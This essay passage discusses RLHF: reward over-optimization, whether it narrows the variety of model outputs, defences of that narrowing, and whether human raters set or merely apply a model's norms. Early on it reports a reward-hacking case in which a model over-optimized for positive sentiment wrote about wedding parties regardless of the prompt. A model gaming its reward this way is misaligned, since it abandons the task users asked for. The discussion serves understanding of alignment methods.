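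*Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes an extreme case, attributing the account to Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers. OpenAI had over-optimized a model with a reward for positive sentiment. The model came to treat wedding parties as the most positive subject and wrote about one whatever the prompt. The reward came from an automatic measure of sentiment, not from people comparing answers, but over-optimizing a reward model could cause the same kind of failure.

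There are good replies to each premise. People with goals wrote most of the training text, so a model that predicts it can also produce manipulation and threats. Directing a base model through its opening text can be risky too, because if the text is presented as the work of a powerful future AI, the model will try to predict what such an AI would write. The third premise applies to most post-training, since supervised fine-tuning also changes the model's estimates. The formula for the best policy also suggests that anyone who knew the starting model and the reward could predict how a perfectly trained model would behave. Much of the unpredictability therefore comes from not knowing which outputs the reward model scores highly, and from training that misses the optimum.

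In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 and rejects the assumption that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment. Commenters disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. One thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Another answered that RLHF gave developers finer control, including over controversial statements, and cited the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without it. The Bing example is weak evidence because it relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model.

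### In defence of narrowing

Defenders of RLHF can accept that it narrows models and argue that this is its purpose. A reliable assistant has to make some outputs very rare, and because a model's probabilities add up to 1, this makes other outputs more common. If a chatbot answers a million questions about medicines a day and one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The base model that named George W. Bush and then switched to plant breeders' rights had more variety than most users want.

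This justifies removing mistakes and harmful replies, but not losing variety among good answers, which also happened on most of the checkable tasks in the Olmo 3 experiments. The methods that kept more variety with little or no loss of quality suggest that developers could avoid part of this loss, though a defender could say that some of it is unavoidable.

A second defence is that a narrow default does little harm if users can override it. Someone who gets a rhyming poem can ask for free verse. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, a model could have a strong default and still adopt the opposite view on request, but only under some training settings, so developers would have to test for this. Users also have to know what to ask for, and a child who has met poems mainly through a chatbot may not know that poems can do without rhyme. On political questions, people may not notice that the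 answer they got was one of several.

The third defence is that without ratings, developers alone would decide what models say, so even imperfect ratings bring in other people's judgment. The strength of this defence depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have. Raters add their own judgment when they choose freely between two poems, but they mostly don't when they apply a company's rules to borderline requests, and the company then keeps nearly as much control as if it wrote the examples itself. The public constitution also shows that outsiders can be involved without ratings.

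Coyne sees an advantage in leaving some decisions with developers. If a company openly treats its raters as an extension of its own judgment, everyone knows whom to hold responsible, whereas spreading decisions over hundreds of anonymous raters could leave nobody accountable. The drawback is that an arbitrary few decide for everyone, which is easier to accept for a chatbot's tone than for how it discusses an election.

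### Do raters shape the norms or carry them out?

Public critics often assume that raters put their own values into models, and they explain a model's habits by where its raters live, how old they are or what dialect they speak. The opposite view is that raters carry out the client's instructions, as a builder follows an architect's plans. Which view is right affects who is to blame for a model's norms and what companies owe raters.

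The InstructGPT researchers took the second view of their project, and they answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's early project gave raters more freedom. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues call guidelines prescriptive if they make raters follow the client's norms, and descriptive if they leave room for the raters' own. Most projects probably contain both approaches, since no guideline covers every case. For example, raters given a rule against insults must still judge whether a particular joke is insulting.

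A practical test of who sets a model's norms is what happens when a rater and the company disagree. If the company corrects the rating or drops the rater, the company sets the norm, even if the rater's click produced it. If the rating stands and changes the model in a way the company didn't expect, the rater has helped shape the norm. Companies have records of such disagreements but rarely publish them, so outsiders can apply the test to only a few projects.

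Critics of the industry's labour practices can argue from either view of how much influence raters have. If raters shape what millions of people read, their work involves judgment, and it is hard to justify treating them as interchangeable and giving them no say in how companies use their ratings. If they only follow instructions, it is unfair to blame a model's values on workers in Nairobi or Manila who could lose their income for breaking the guidelines.

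A defender of the companies could reply that many employees exercise judgment without controlling what happens to the result, as when a translator has no say in which books a publisher prints. This is a fair reply to the demand for control, but not to complaints about low or missing pay. It also limits what companies can claim, because Coyne's authority role requires raters who represent the public and are free to disagree. Raters who need the next task, work against a clock and risk removal for unusual answers don't meet that description, so a company that relies on them can't present its model's norms as the public's choice.
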